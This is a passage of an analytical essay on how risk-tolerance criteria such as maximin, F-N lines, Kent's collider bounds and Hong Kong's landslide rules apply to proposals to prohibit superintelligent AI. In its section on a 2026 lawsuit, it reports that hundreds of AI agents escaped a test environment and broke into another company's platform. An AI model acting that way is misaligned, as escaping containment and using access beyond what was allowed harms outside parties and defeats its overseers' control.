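- the people deciding have no reliable probabilities;
- they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
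- the other options have outcomes that they can't accept.

Gardiner also requires the outcomes to be realistic, so that people can't block an action by inventing a disaster.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more sceptical. In "Maximin" (2020), he argues that the rule usually makes regulation worse, though he finds it attractive in some cases. In some of these, maximin adds nothing, because the catastrophe is likely enough or bad enough that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would justify preventing it. The rule makes a difference when nobody can assign probabilities, or when the very worst outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones. Even then, Sunstein hesitates if prevention would be extremely expensive or would give up very large gains.

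AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Extinction is plainly unacceptable, and many researchers consider it a realistic possibility. But campaigners for prohibition often quote probabilities of 10% or more. If those figures are reliable, the campaigners don't need maximin, because a 10% chance of extinction fails almost any test. If the figures are guesses, Gardiner's first condition holds, but the figures are then weak evidence that the danger is high. His condition about gains is even harder to meet, because a person with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what AI could discover. And if stopping AI also leaves some chance of extinction, from a pandemic for example, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

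### Which possibilities count

Taken literally, a ban on any chance of catastrophe would forbid almost everything. A teacher who explains chemistry to a class very slightly raises the chance that a student will someday make a terrible weapon, but not teaching it very slightly raises the chance that nobody will find the drug that stops a plague. A prohibition therefore needs a test of which possibilities count.

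*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests one in a million as a cautious boundary for taking small probabilities seriously, because people routinely insure against risks of that size or try to reduce them. It treats a chance of one in ten billion as reasonably safe to ignore. Another post on the forum, *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, warns that people who reason about chances near one in a billion tend to confuse themselves.

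Setting a numerical boundary makes the prohibition usable but turns it into a strict frequency limit. The limit also has to apply to the combined risk, just as Hong Kong's assessors add up rare events. If 10,000 laboratories each had a one-in-two-million chance per year of releasing a virus that ended civilisation, each would be under the one-in-a-million boundary, but together they would have about a 0.5% chance per year. Someone who believes that nobody may risk the end of civilisation therefore can't approve each laboratory without considering their combined risk.

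Taleb and colleagues prefer to ask whether the harm could spread through a whole system. They use this test to answer the complaint that precaution would leave people too frightened to cross the road. A pedestrian's mistake kills one person and doesn't cause others to make the same mistake. The Loch Ness monster, if it existed, would be a danger only at Loch Ness. Scratching one's nose might in theory set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth, but life has survived trillions of small disturbances over three billion years.

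The first two replies depend on how harm spreads, but the third depends on a track record, which is evidence of low probability. The test therefore still relies on probability, even though it was meant to avoid calculating it. Its results are also open to dispute. Taleb and colleagues would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed, but would judge small amounts of nuclear power by ordinary cost-benefit analysis because its accidents are local. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power but only to restrict genetic engineering.

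The most advanced AI would count under either test, at least if its developers' warnings are roughly right. Software can spread around the world, and the probabilities the developers mention are far above one in a million. *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs* argues that enormous stakes don't make an argument suspect if the probability is substantial. Small models, university research and chip factories are harder to classify. Each could contribute something to a catastrophe, so a prohibition needs a threshold below which a contribution is too small to matter.

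### Banning an outcome, an activity, or an activity for now

A government could not enforce a ban on extinction by AI by punishing violations, because no court would be left to do so. Even if it let developers decide how to avoid that outcome, officials would have to act on the risk beforehand, and they would again need to decide how low a risk is low enough.

A ban is easier to check than a limit on probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as "categorically intolerable". An inspector who finds a stockpile of nerve gas can report a violation without estimating the probability that someone will use it.

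Banning an activity doesn't always make the feared outcome less likely, which weakens the case for absolute prohibition. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, aims to eliminate the world's nuclear arsenals. In *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity*, Kallenborn (2024) argues that such a ban would increase the danger. If he is right, someone whose only aim is to prevent extinction should oppose the treaty, though someone who thinks it wrong to possess the weapons at all could still support it.

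*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) shows what a ban on an activity might involve for AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Inspectors cannot check a data centre for superintelligence, so the draft agreement limits the computation that developers use to train a model. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

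The lower limit works like Hong Kong's cut-off, since the agreement does not address any danger that remains below it. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they set the limits low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times as much computation in training as the upper limit allows. The ban would therefore forbid new training runs of a size that developers have already completed without disaster. Limits on computation become less useful as methods improve, so the draft also restricts some research.

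Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers know how to avoid the catastrophic risks, which could take decades. A temporary ban of this kind requires developers to show that a project is safe, instead of requiring officials to show that it is dangerous.

The best-known proposal for AI is a conditional prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The text, as given by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, allows the ban to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the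 usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

Russell's description fits the first condition better than the second. Even if every scientist agreed that a system was safe, the prohibition would stay in place until the public supported lifting it. That makes it partly a demand for consent, which F-N charts don't include. The institute's own American poll found that 64% favoured waiting for scientific agreement on safety and control, and 5% favoured the existing lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that overstates the result, since people who don't support the status quo may be undecided.

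The safety condition doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. Scientists could agree that a project would be safe even if one meant a 1% chance of disaster and another meant one in a billion. Small changes in wording matter too. The October statement requires agreement that superintelligence will be done safely. A later declaration, which Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* presents for signature, requires consensus that it "can be done safely". That is much easier to meet, because a careful laboratory could satisfy it while a careless competitor prepared to build the same thing.

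Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares are more severe in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they don't want a permanent ban either. They say humanity should build smarter-than-human AI eventually (*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website). They oppose even an international project to build it now, because they think nobody yet knows enough to do so safely. Until that changes, they want a treaty with monitoring and strict enforcement, even against countries that don't accept the danger. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything less would be a "sad little consolation prize", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

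In November 2026 four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an order against developing or deploying any system more capable than the company's best at the time of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones on their own. The order would ban an activity, and as EconoTimes describes it, the ban wouldn't depend on a future finding of safety. It would bind only the companies in the case, so other developers could continue. No court had ruled by 13 November, when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared.

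### Size of harm or high odds?

None of these campaigns relies on the size of the harm alone. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to claiming certainty, arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would cause human extinction. For someone who accepts this, the debate about tiny probabilities is irrelevant.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, also argues for prohibition to people who don't accept the main case for AI doom. It says that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. This argument is much easier to defend than the main case. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the main case unproven, but an unproven case can still have more than a 5% chance of being right.

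Scher and colleagues argue in the same way from a 10% chance of extinction, which they say many experts consider about right. They note that the nuclear industry and others take strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Spread evenly over 50 years, a 10% chance is 0.2% per year, which is two million times the frequency at which Hong Kong refuses to accept 1,000 deaths. If the 10% is roughly right, any ordinary risk criterion would also forbid the project, so their conclusion doesn't require an absolute prohibition.

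The evidence for such figures is expert opinion. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two leading AI conferences, in which 48% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. They also quote individual researchers, whose estimates range from "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" to more than 80%. These researchers had all signed a public warning about extinction from AI, so they aren't a representative group. Yudkowsky and Soares dislike single figures because the probability depends on what society does. Someone who gives a high figure may think disaster is unavoidable, or may think people could prevent it but won't.

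The nonprofits suing in San Francisco base their case on high odds of disaster, enormous harm and a lack of control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimates about a 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover many disasters short of extinction. To show the size of the harm, the plaintiffs cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

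The plaintiffs also describe harm that has already happened. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into another company's platform. The legal claims depend more on events like this than on extinction. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. A judge could accept these claims without deciding how likely extinction is. But the order the plaintiffs seek is poorly suited to this part of the case, because it would stop more capable systems but leave in use the existing ones, which they say are already causing harm.

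The October 2025 statement is the hardest to classify. Its introduction, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists unemployment, loss of freedom, threats to national security and "even potential human extinction", without indicating how likely any of them is. Signatories can therefore agree on the prohibition for different reasons. Russell relies on probability, saying that developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "highly risky" and says nobody needs it to get the most from AI. If Fry is right about that, even a small risk would not be worth taking, and he could reject superintelligence without an absolute rule.

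## The case for extending the line to larger death tolls

Someone can reject an absolute ban and still demand extraordinary caution. If an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, the same rule can cover a gas explosion, a pandemic and the end of humanity. The tolerated frequency shrinks as the death toll rises but never reaches zero, however high the toll.

The main argument for extending the line is that it gives every death the same weight. Hong Kong's rule sets the same limit for an accident that kills 2,000 people and one that kills two billion, so an engineer who reduced the possible toll from two billion to 2,000 would get no credit. An absolute ban treats every chance of extinction alike, so it gives no credit for making extinction less likely. A line that keeps falling gives credit for reducing either the death toll or its probability.

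The fullest case for this approach comes from a dispute about physics experiments. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked how improbable the end of the world has to be before an experiment may go ahead. He thought nobody had seriously examined the question.

### The collider bounds

In 1999 some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, designed to smash gold nuclei together, might destroy the Earth. The most discussed danger was a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would fuse with ordinary nuclei, grow, and eventually consume the planet. Most physicists were convinced on theoretical grounds that this couldn't happen. If the theory was right, the risk was exactly zero.

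Two groups also each used astronomical observations to set an upper limit on the risk, since cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. Busza and colleagues reasoned that the Moon would not have lasted 4.5 billion years if such collisions readily produced dangerous strangelets. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of supernovae, since strangelets would destroy stars too.

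| Evidence and assumptions | Highest risk over the collider's ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, main result | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon, more cautious | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

The last column shows each bound multiplied by the world population at the time, about six billion. The figures are upper bounds, so the true risk could be zero in every row. But the bounds aren't very firm. Kent points out that if the risk had been as high as the Moon figures allow, the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

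The physicists' comments on these numbers were much more confident than the numbers justified. In their first version, Busza and colleagues gave bounds ten times higher than those in the table and described a one-in-10,000 bound on destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. At their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per decade, the risk over those 50 million decades adds up to one, so the bound was compatible with a high chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

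After Kent objected, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and declined to choose an acceptable upper limit, though they still considered the theoretical case sufficient. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the original version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get a new authorisation.

### 120 expected deaths

A 2 in 100 million chance of dying is trivial to any one person. Kent compares it to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But when six billion people face that risk together, the expected number of deaths is 120 (2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 billion).

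The gap between individual and societal risk is widest for accidents that could kill everyone. Hong Kong limits individual risk to 1 in 100,000 per year. A technology with that chance of killing everyone would just meet the limit, even though the expected number of deaths would be 80,000 per year in today's population of about eight billion.

Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on collider safety at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. His objection is understandable, because the collider would kill everybody or, far more probably, nobody, but not 120 people.

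Kent defends the multiplication with two assumptions from standard risk analysis. The first is that a community should regard a gamble as at least as bad as losing the average amount for certain, which is why people buy insurance even though insurers profit from it. The second is that the deaths of N people are at least N times as bad as one death. Together they imply that a 2-in-100-million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thinks politicians clearly wouldn't have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and guesses that most people would accept fewer than about ten deaths.

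His second assumption is modest, and anyone who counts lives equally already accepts it. The question about the politicians is a weaker argument. People object to an experiment that will certainly kill someone, but they approve roads and dams knowing that construction workers will probably die. Some of the hostility to a collider that kills 120 people may come from the certainty of the deaths rather than their number. Still, 120 expected deaths is a lot for a physics experiment, and it was wrong to call that "negligible".

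The same arithmetic is now common in arguments about AI. Gowers (2026) uses it in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* to explain why another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, wants colleagues to work on AI safety. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Likewise, a company that raised the probability by 0.1% would cause more than eight million deaths in expectation, even if extinction never happened.

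### From a radiation rule to 10⁻¹⁵

If one expected death is already more than negligible, the chance of killing six billion people has to be well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Kent considers even that too lenient, because regulators hold ordinary industry to stricter limits. For comparison, he cites advice from Britain's National Radiological Protection Board on the disposal of solid radioactive waste.

The board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until it was below one in a million per year. It also set a separate limit of one in a million per year for unlikely natural events that could cause serious harm. Kent supposes that a typical accident under these rules would kill about five people, and scales the limit to the whole population:

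10⁻⁶ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year

5 × 10⁻⁶ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

Someone who is especially averse to large disasters would want an even lower limit, so Kent concludes that an acceptable risk of global catastrophe should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

The weak point in this calculation is the number five. The board's figures limit the risk to each individual in the group most exposed to the site, so they stay the same whether the group has five members or 300. Kent notes that these groups ranged from a few people to a few hundred. If an accident killed 300, the same calculation would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is sixty times looser. The board's firm upper limit was also ten times higher, at one in 100,000 per year. The method is still sound, but 10⁻¹⁵ could easily be off by a factor of several hundred.

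Kent then adds the people who would never be born. He assumes a population of about ten billion, lifespans of 100 years and an Earth that stays habitable for another billion years, which gives 10¹⁷ future lives. This is about ten million times the number of people alive, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. He ignores the possibility that people will settle other planets, which would lower the limit further.

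He admits that this step is controversial, partly because it's hard to say who suffers the loss if future people never exist. He asks readers whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet fit for life. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases, so anyone who answers yes must think something besides those deaths matters.

Counting future lives also reintroduces a sudden drop in the limit. For an accident that kills 99% of today's population, the 10⁻³/N line from the earlier examples allows a frequency of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ per year. If the last 1% die too, N jumps from eight billion to 10¹⁷, and the limit falls to 10⁻²⁰ per year. This drop is far bigger than Hong Kong's at 1,000 deaths, but it has a clearer justification, because if 1% of people survived, they could rebuild and have descendants.

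### Carrying existing lines to eight billion

Kent built his limit from a radiation rule, but anyone can extend an F-N line directly. Existing criteria supply several starting points:

- Hong Kong's upper line, read as 10⁻³/N and without the ceiling.
- HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable above one in 5,000 per year. That is a single point. With a slope of −1, the line through it is 10⁻²/N.
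- The Dutch line is 10⁻³/N². It passes through 10⁻⁵ at ten deaths and 10⁻⁷ at 100.

The table continues each line and adds Kent's radiation rule, updated to a population of eight billion, and Hong Kong's actual ceiling.

| Rule | Limit per year at 1,000 deaths | At 1 million | At 8 billion | Falls to one in a billion at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong's line, no ceiling | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 million deaths |
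| HSE's point, slope −1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 10 million |
| Dutch line, slope −2 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1,000 |
| Kent's radiation rule, slope −1 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5,000 |
| Hong Kong's ceiling | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 |

If Hong Kong's limit were extended to eight billion deaths, it would allow an event of that size on average once in eight trillion years, which is nearly 600 times the age of the universe.

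When a line is extended to very large death tolls, its starting point matters much less than its slope. HSE's line is ten times looser than Hong Kong's at every death toll. The Hong Kong and Dutch lines start from the same value at one death, but at eight billion deaths they differ by a factor of eight billion. Someone who extends a line therefore needs a good reason for the slope. Regulators' existing use of it is a poor reason, because they chose it for accidents with tens or hundreds of deaths.

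In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj checks whether a slope is reasonable by working out what it implies about the value of a life. At slope −1, every death has the same weight however many people die together. At slope −2, the weight of each death grows in proportion to the size of the accident, so a death in an accident that kills 1,000 counts 1,000 times as much as a death alone. If preventing a single death is worth seven million Swiss francs, an accident with 1,000 deaths then costs about seven trillion francs. Høj compares such sums with world output, which is less than 100 trillion francs per year, and concludes that steep lines are a bad way to represent the wider damage from large accidents.

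The result is even stranger at eight billion deaths, where the implied cost is about 4.5 × 10²⁶ francs, or more than four trillion years of world output. Extinction would destroy much more than an economy, but analysts can count the further loss explicitly, as Kent does with future lives. The Dutch slope gives extinction 640 times as much weight as even his 10¹⁷ lives do. A slope of −1 is much easier to defend at this scale, and those who value future lives can add them separately.

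But if every death counts equally, that is a reason to abandon lines altogether. Two projects can pass the same line with very different numbers of expected deaths. Høj quotes a 1997 paper by Evans and Verlander, who found line criteria inconsistent for this kind of reason and preferred to minimise the average harm. Kent's calculation is closer to their approach than to an F-N chart, because he limits expected deaths without using a curve. For extinction, the two methods are nearly the same, because there is only one death toll to test.

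### Where the ceiling and the line cross

Hong Kong's ceiling and its extended line cross at one million deaths, above which the line is stricter. For an AI-assisted attack that would kill 100,000 people, the line allows a frequency of 10⁻⁸ per year and the ceiling allows 10⁻⁹. For extinction, the ceiling allows a frequency 8,000 times higher than the line does. A project just under the ceiling could carry up to eight expected deaths per year from extinction risk, compared with one per thousand years for a project on the line.

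For the largest disasters, the ceiling is by far the more permissive rule, though it looks more cautious because officials describe it in absolute terms. A regulator worried mainly about accidents with thousands of deaths might still prefer the ceiling.

A regulator could combine the two limits by applying whichever is lower. The tolerated frequency would then stay at one in a billion from 1,000 to one million deaths and fall with the line after that. The regulator would have to drop the cut-off for the largest accidents. Beyond one million deaths, the line's limit is below the frequency at which Hong Kong's assessors may leave an event out, so an assessor who kept the cut-off would never apply the line there. With the Dutch slope, the conflict begins at 1,000 deaths, so extending the Dutch line while keeping this cut-off would have no effect.

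The collider shows how demanding the extended lines are. The main supernova bound is equivalent to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, or 12 expected deaths per year among six billion people. That is twice Hong Kong's cut-off but 12,000 times the extended Hong Kong line. Even the most favourable Moon bound is 12 times that line and slightly above HSE's. These are only bounds, so the collider may well have complied with every line, but the astronomical evidence couldn't establish that it did.

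A common objection is that nothing could pass such a test, and that taking it seriously would mean giving up collider experiments and much else. Kent calls this defeatism. He notes that regulators already use limits of one in a million quite widely, and he thinks careful work could push the risk from a particular mechanism many orders of magnitude lower. Brookhaven, for example, could have paid for more theoretical research and begun with smaller experiments that tested the new physics. He accepts that some interesting experiments would have to wait or never happen. He would reconsider a limit that proved impossible to apply consistently, but he wants to see actual examples first.

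His answer is persuasive for a collider, where physicists can describe the feared mechanism exactly and look for natural versions of it. AI has no such natural experiment. Kent also concedes that large benefits might justify a looser limit, but he does not concede that they could make a risk negligible.

Other critics object that people accept some risk of death to enjoy life, as when they ski, smoke or drive for fun, and that perhaps humanity too should refuse to let tiny risks spoil its existence. Kent grants that this is arguable, but replies that most people value saving lives, and that nobody has proposed another basis for extinction policy that commands similar agreement. Skiing also differs from extinction risk in that skiers mostly endanger themselves.

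### Asteroids as a yardstick

People who find 10⁻¹³ or 10⁻¹⁵ unrealistic often suggest comparing artificial risks with natural ones. Kent gives the chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth as about one in 100 million per year. Such an impact would probably cause mass extinctions that might include humans, so he estimates the chance of human extinction from one at between one in a billion and one in 100 million per year. With today's population, that is between 8 and 80 expected deaths per year.

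Natural risk therefore exceeds all the extended lines. The asteroid risk is 8,000 to 80,000 times what Hong Kong's line would tolerate for eight billion deaths. The asteroid risk is close to Hong Kong's cut-off, but only by coincidence, since officials chose the cut-off for gas depots and chlorine stores.

Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is below about one in a billion per year. Cautious supporters want the risk to be far smaller than that. The test is appealing because, if humanity already lives with a risk of this size, a much smaller addition hardly changes its prospects, and reducing the addition further would achieve less than watching for asteroids.

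That is a sound argument about where to spend money, but it doesn't justify creating the risk. Kent observes that everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway, yet an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that natural deaths far outnumbered the ones it caused. He adds that the asteroid threat isn't strictly unavoidable, since researchers are working on ways to counter it. If they succeeded, the natural risk would fall, and a collider or an AI company would have to meet a stricter limit because of unrelated work on asteroids. The test also doesn't limit how many projects may use the allowance. A hundred technologies that each just matched the asteroid risk would together add a hundred times that risk.

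The natural background is also poorly known. Kent chooses asteroids because he considers them the largest natural extinction risk that anyone can estimate reasonably well, so his choice leaves out risks that can't be estimated that well. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years. If the natural extinction risk were one in 100,000 per year, humanity would have had about a 5% chance of lasting this long, so the true figure is probably lower. But the chance would have been 74% at one in a million per year and more than 99% at one in 100 million, so survival so far can't distinguish well between those two rates, although one is a hundred times the other. A developer who wanted a generous limit could use the higher rate as the background.

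### Compton's three in a million

The first person to propose a limit without deriving it from an existing rule seems to have been Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the American atomic bomb project. Before the first test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos had considered whether a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere or oceans and end life on Earth. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to her, he had decided to stop the tests if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculations had put it slightly below that.

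Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced such a number. The Los Alamos report argues from established physics that a runaway reaction is unreasonable to expect. It notes that the real process might be more complicated than the analysis and recommends more work, but it gives no probability of catastrophe. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the original research. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

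Bethe's dismissal rules out three in a million as an estimate of the danger, but it leaves open whether Compton would have accepted that much risk. Kent infers that he would have, because Compton apparently never corrected an article that made him look willing to risk humanity's survival. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the figure amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton was weighing it against the consequences of losing a race to Nazi Germany, and few people would accept the same risk for a physics experiment or a commercial product. Buck's readers don't seem to have objected, since no controversy followed.

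### Russell's limit for AI

Stuart Russell, who signed the October 2025 statement and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed the best-known numerical limit for the risk of human extinction from AI. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) quotes his argument that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the limit for extinction should lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

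Russell gave a different reason in testimony on 2 December 2025, before the trial in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that people need confidence that the risk is comparable to the background risk from asteroids "and so on", or lower. He said humanity would accept a level close to one in 100 million per year as reasonable. That is a claim about public opinion, and he cited no survey. It is also a version of the asteroid test and has the same problems.

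Russell's meltdown argument is far more lenient than ordinary safety rules would be if they were scaled in proportion to the death toll. He would require extinction to be 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown. That ratio would fit a line of slope −1 only if the meltdown killed between 80 million and 800 million people. If it killed 1,000, the limit for eight billion deaths would be about 10⁻¹⁴ per year, roughly 80,000 to 800,000 times stricter than the range he gave.

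Perhaps he didn't intend to scale anything in proportion and wanted a limit that nobody could call unreasonable. His other remarks support different readings. NDTV reports that he urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", which is very close to what an F-N chart does. But in an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he said that the acceptable level for human extinction would presumably be zero. That would be a prohibition, which a falling line can't express because it never reaches zero. In Whitworth's interview he likewise compared advanced AI to an aeroplane that carries the whole world and never lands, and said people shouldn't board it unless they are "absolutely sure that everyone has done their job".

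Russell concluded that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Given his limits, this implies a yearly extinction risk of about one in 1,000, or roughly 10% over a century. Whitworth cites technology executives' estimates of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, with no time period. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that estimate from a safety researcher leaving Anthropic, for the next ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 1% per year, which is one million to ten million times Russell's limits and 80 billion times Hong Kong's extended line.

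The choice between these limits would matter more if a developer somehow reduced the yearly risk of extinction to one in ten billion. That risk would satisfy Russell's numerical limits, the asteroid test and Hong Kong's cut-off, but it would still be about 80 times the maximum under HSE's extended line and 800 times the maximum under Hong Kong's extended line.

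## The case that the criteria do not reach this far

Existing criterion lines can give limits that differ by a factor of billions when they are extended to eight billion deaths. That could be a reason to look harder for the right slope. It could also mean that there is no right slope, because regulators never meant these lines to cover an accident of that size. If so, the criteria don't apply to a risk of human extinction, and such a risk neither passes nor fails them.

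### One site and its neighbours

Regulators drew F-N lines for sites like fuel depots. Officials know roughly who is in danger from a depot, and different depots endanger different people, so each site can have its own limit.

An AI system that might kill everyone has no consultation zone, and every developer endangers the same eight billion people. The total risk allowed by a limit per site therefore depends heavily on what counts as a site. A limit for each model would allow more risk than the same limit for each company. The consultants who wrote Hong Kong's landslide criteria had a similar problem because a hillside has no site boundary. They set the unit at 500 metres of natural slope, which typically endangers about as many people as an industrial plant does, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI.

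Even a modest change of setting can make a chart hard to use. Engineers in western Canada have applied Hong Kong's landslide chart at more than 50 sites. Hong Kong's routine assessments consider landslides up to the size expected once in 1,000 years, but the Canadian engineers usually included those expected once in 2,500 years, and sometimes once in 10,000. Almost every site fell in the unacceptable or ALARP region, even where only one building was in danger. The barriers and channels needed to meet the criteria typically cost millions or tens of millions of Canadian dollars. Many towns couldn't raise the money, and residents generally stayed in their homes.

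The vertical axis, which shows yearly frequency, is also a problem. To estimate how often tanks burst, engineers can start from the number of past bursts and the number of years that tanks have stood. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody could record it if it did. A yearly figure for it only reflects how strongly somebody expects it, given a theory of how it might happen. Such a figure may be reasonable, but the chart's designers had a different kind of number in mind.

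When an event can happen only once, the analyst can also choose the period over which to average its risk. Suppose a company switches on a system that has a 1% chance of killing everyone in its first year and is harmless after that. Averaged over 50 years, the risk is 0.02% per year, and averaged over ten million years, it meets Hong Kong's cut-off of one in a billion per year. Nobody would accept the last calculation, but the chart has no rule against it. A depot raises this problem less, because its risk continues for as long as it operates.

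A simple solution to this difficulty is to limit the total probability over the whole project. But an assessor who does that changes the quantity on the chart's vertical axis, and so needs a new limit.

### How Hong Kong extended its chart for landslides

Hong Kong's government had to reconsider its 1,000-death ceiling in the late 1990s, when it wanted risk criteria for landslides on natural hillsides. ERM-Hong Kong's *Landslides and Boulder Falls from Natural Terrain* (1998), a consultancy report for the government, used the 1993 rules for hazardous installations as its benchmark. The resulting chart keeps a sloping line of 10⁻³/N but raises the ceiling to 5,000 deaths. Between 1,000 and 5,000 deaths, a landslide below the line falls in an "intense scrutiny region".

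The consultants probably made this change because a ceiling is much less useful for a hill than for a gas tank. Nobody can move the slope, and in Hong Kong the people below it often live in tower blocks. A large landslide that brought down a few crowded blocks could kill more than 1,000 people. The original ceiling would have made any such estate unacceptable unless the accident was rarer than once in a billion years, and it's hard to see how an engineer could show that for a steep hillside in a city with heavy seasonal rain. This would explain why they wanted a looser limit, but not why they chose 5,000.

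Intense scrutiny has some practical effect, since the consultants recommended that the government be willing to pay up to 20 times the usual value of a life to prevent deaths in this region. A landslide that would kill 2,000 people once in ten million years causes 0.0002 expected deaths per year. If preventing one death is normally worth $7 million, the government should spend up to $28,000 a year to remove the danger (0.0002 × 20 × $7 million). Even with the factor of 20, that is a small sum for a possible 2,000 deaths, because the probability is so low.

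ERM-Hong Kong intended the criteria as a provisional guide, to be finalised after engineers had tested them at real sites and the government had consulted the profession. Twenty-seven years into the trial, the Geotechnical Engineering Office's *Landslide Risk Management and the Role of Quantitative Risk Assessment Techniques* (2025) still calls them interim. It says the office, the government body responsible for slope safety, will finalise them after enough trial use.

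The office's engineers were still using the 1998 criteria in June 2026. That month, in *Recent advancement in the application of Quantitative Risk Assessment*, Li, Li and colleagues reported on three sites where few people would be in danger: a car park, a site with greenhouses and a security post, and a public toilet. The car park had the highest risk, at about one expected death every 25,000 years. None of the three sites fell in the unacceptable region.

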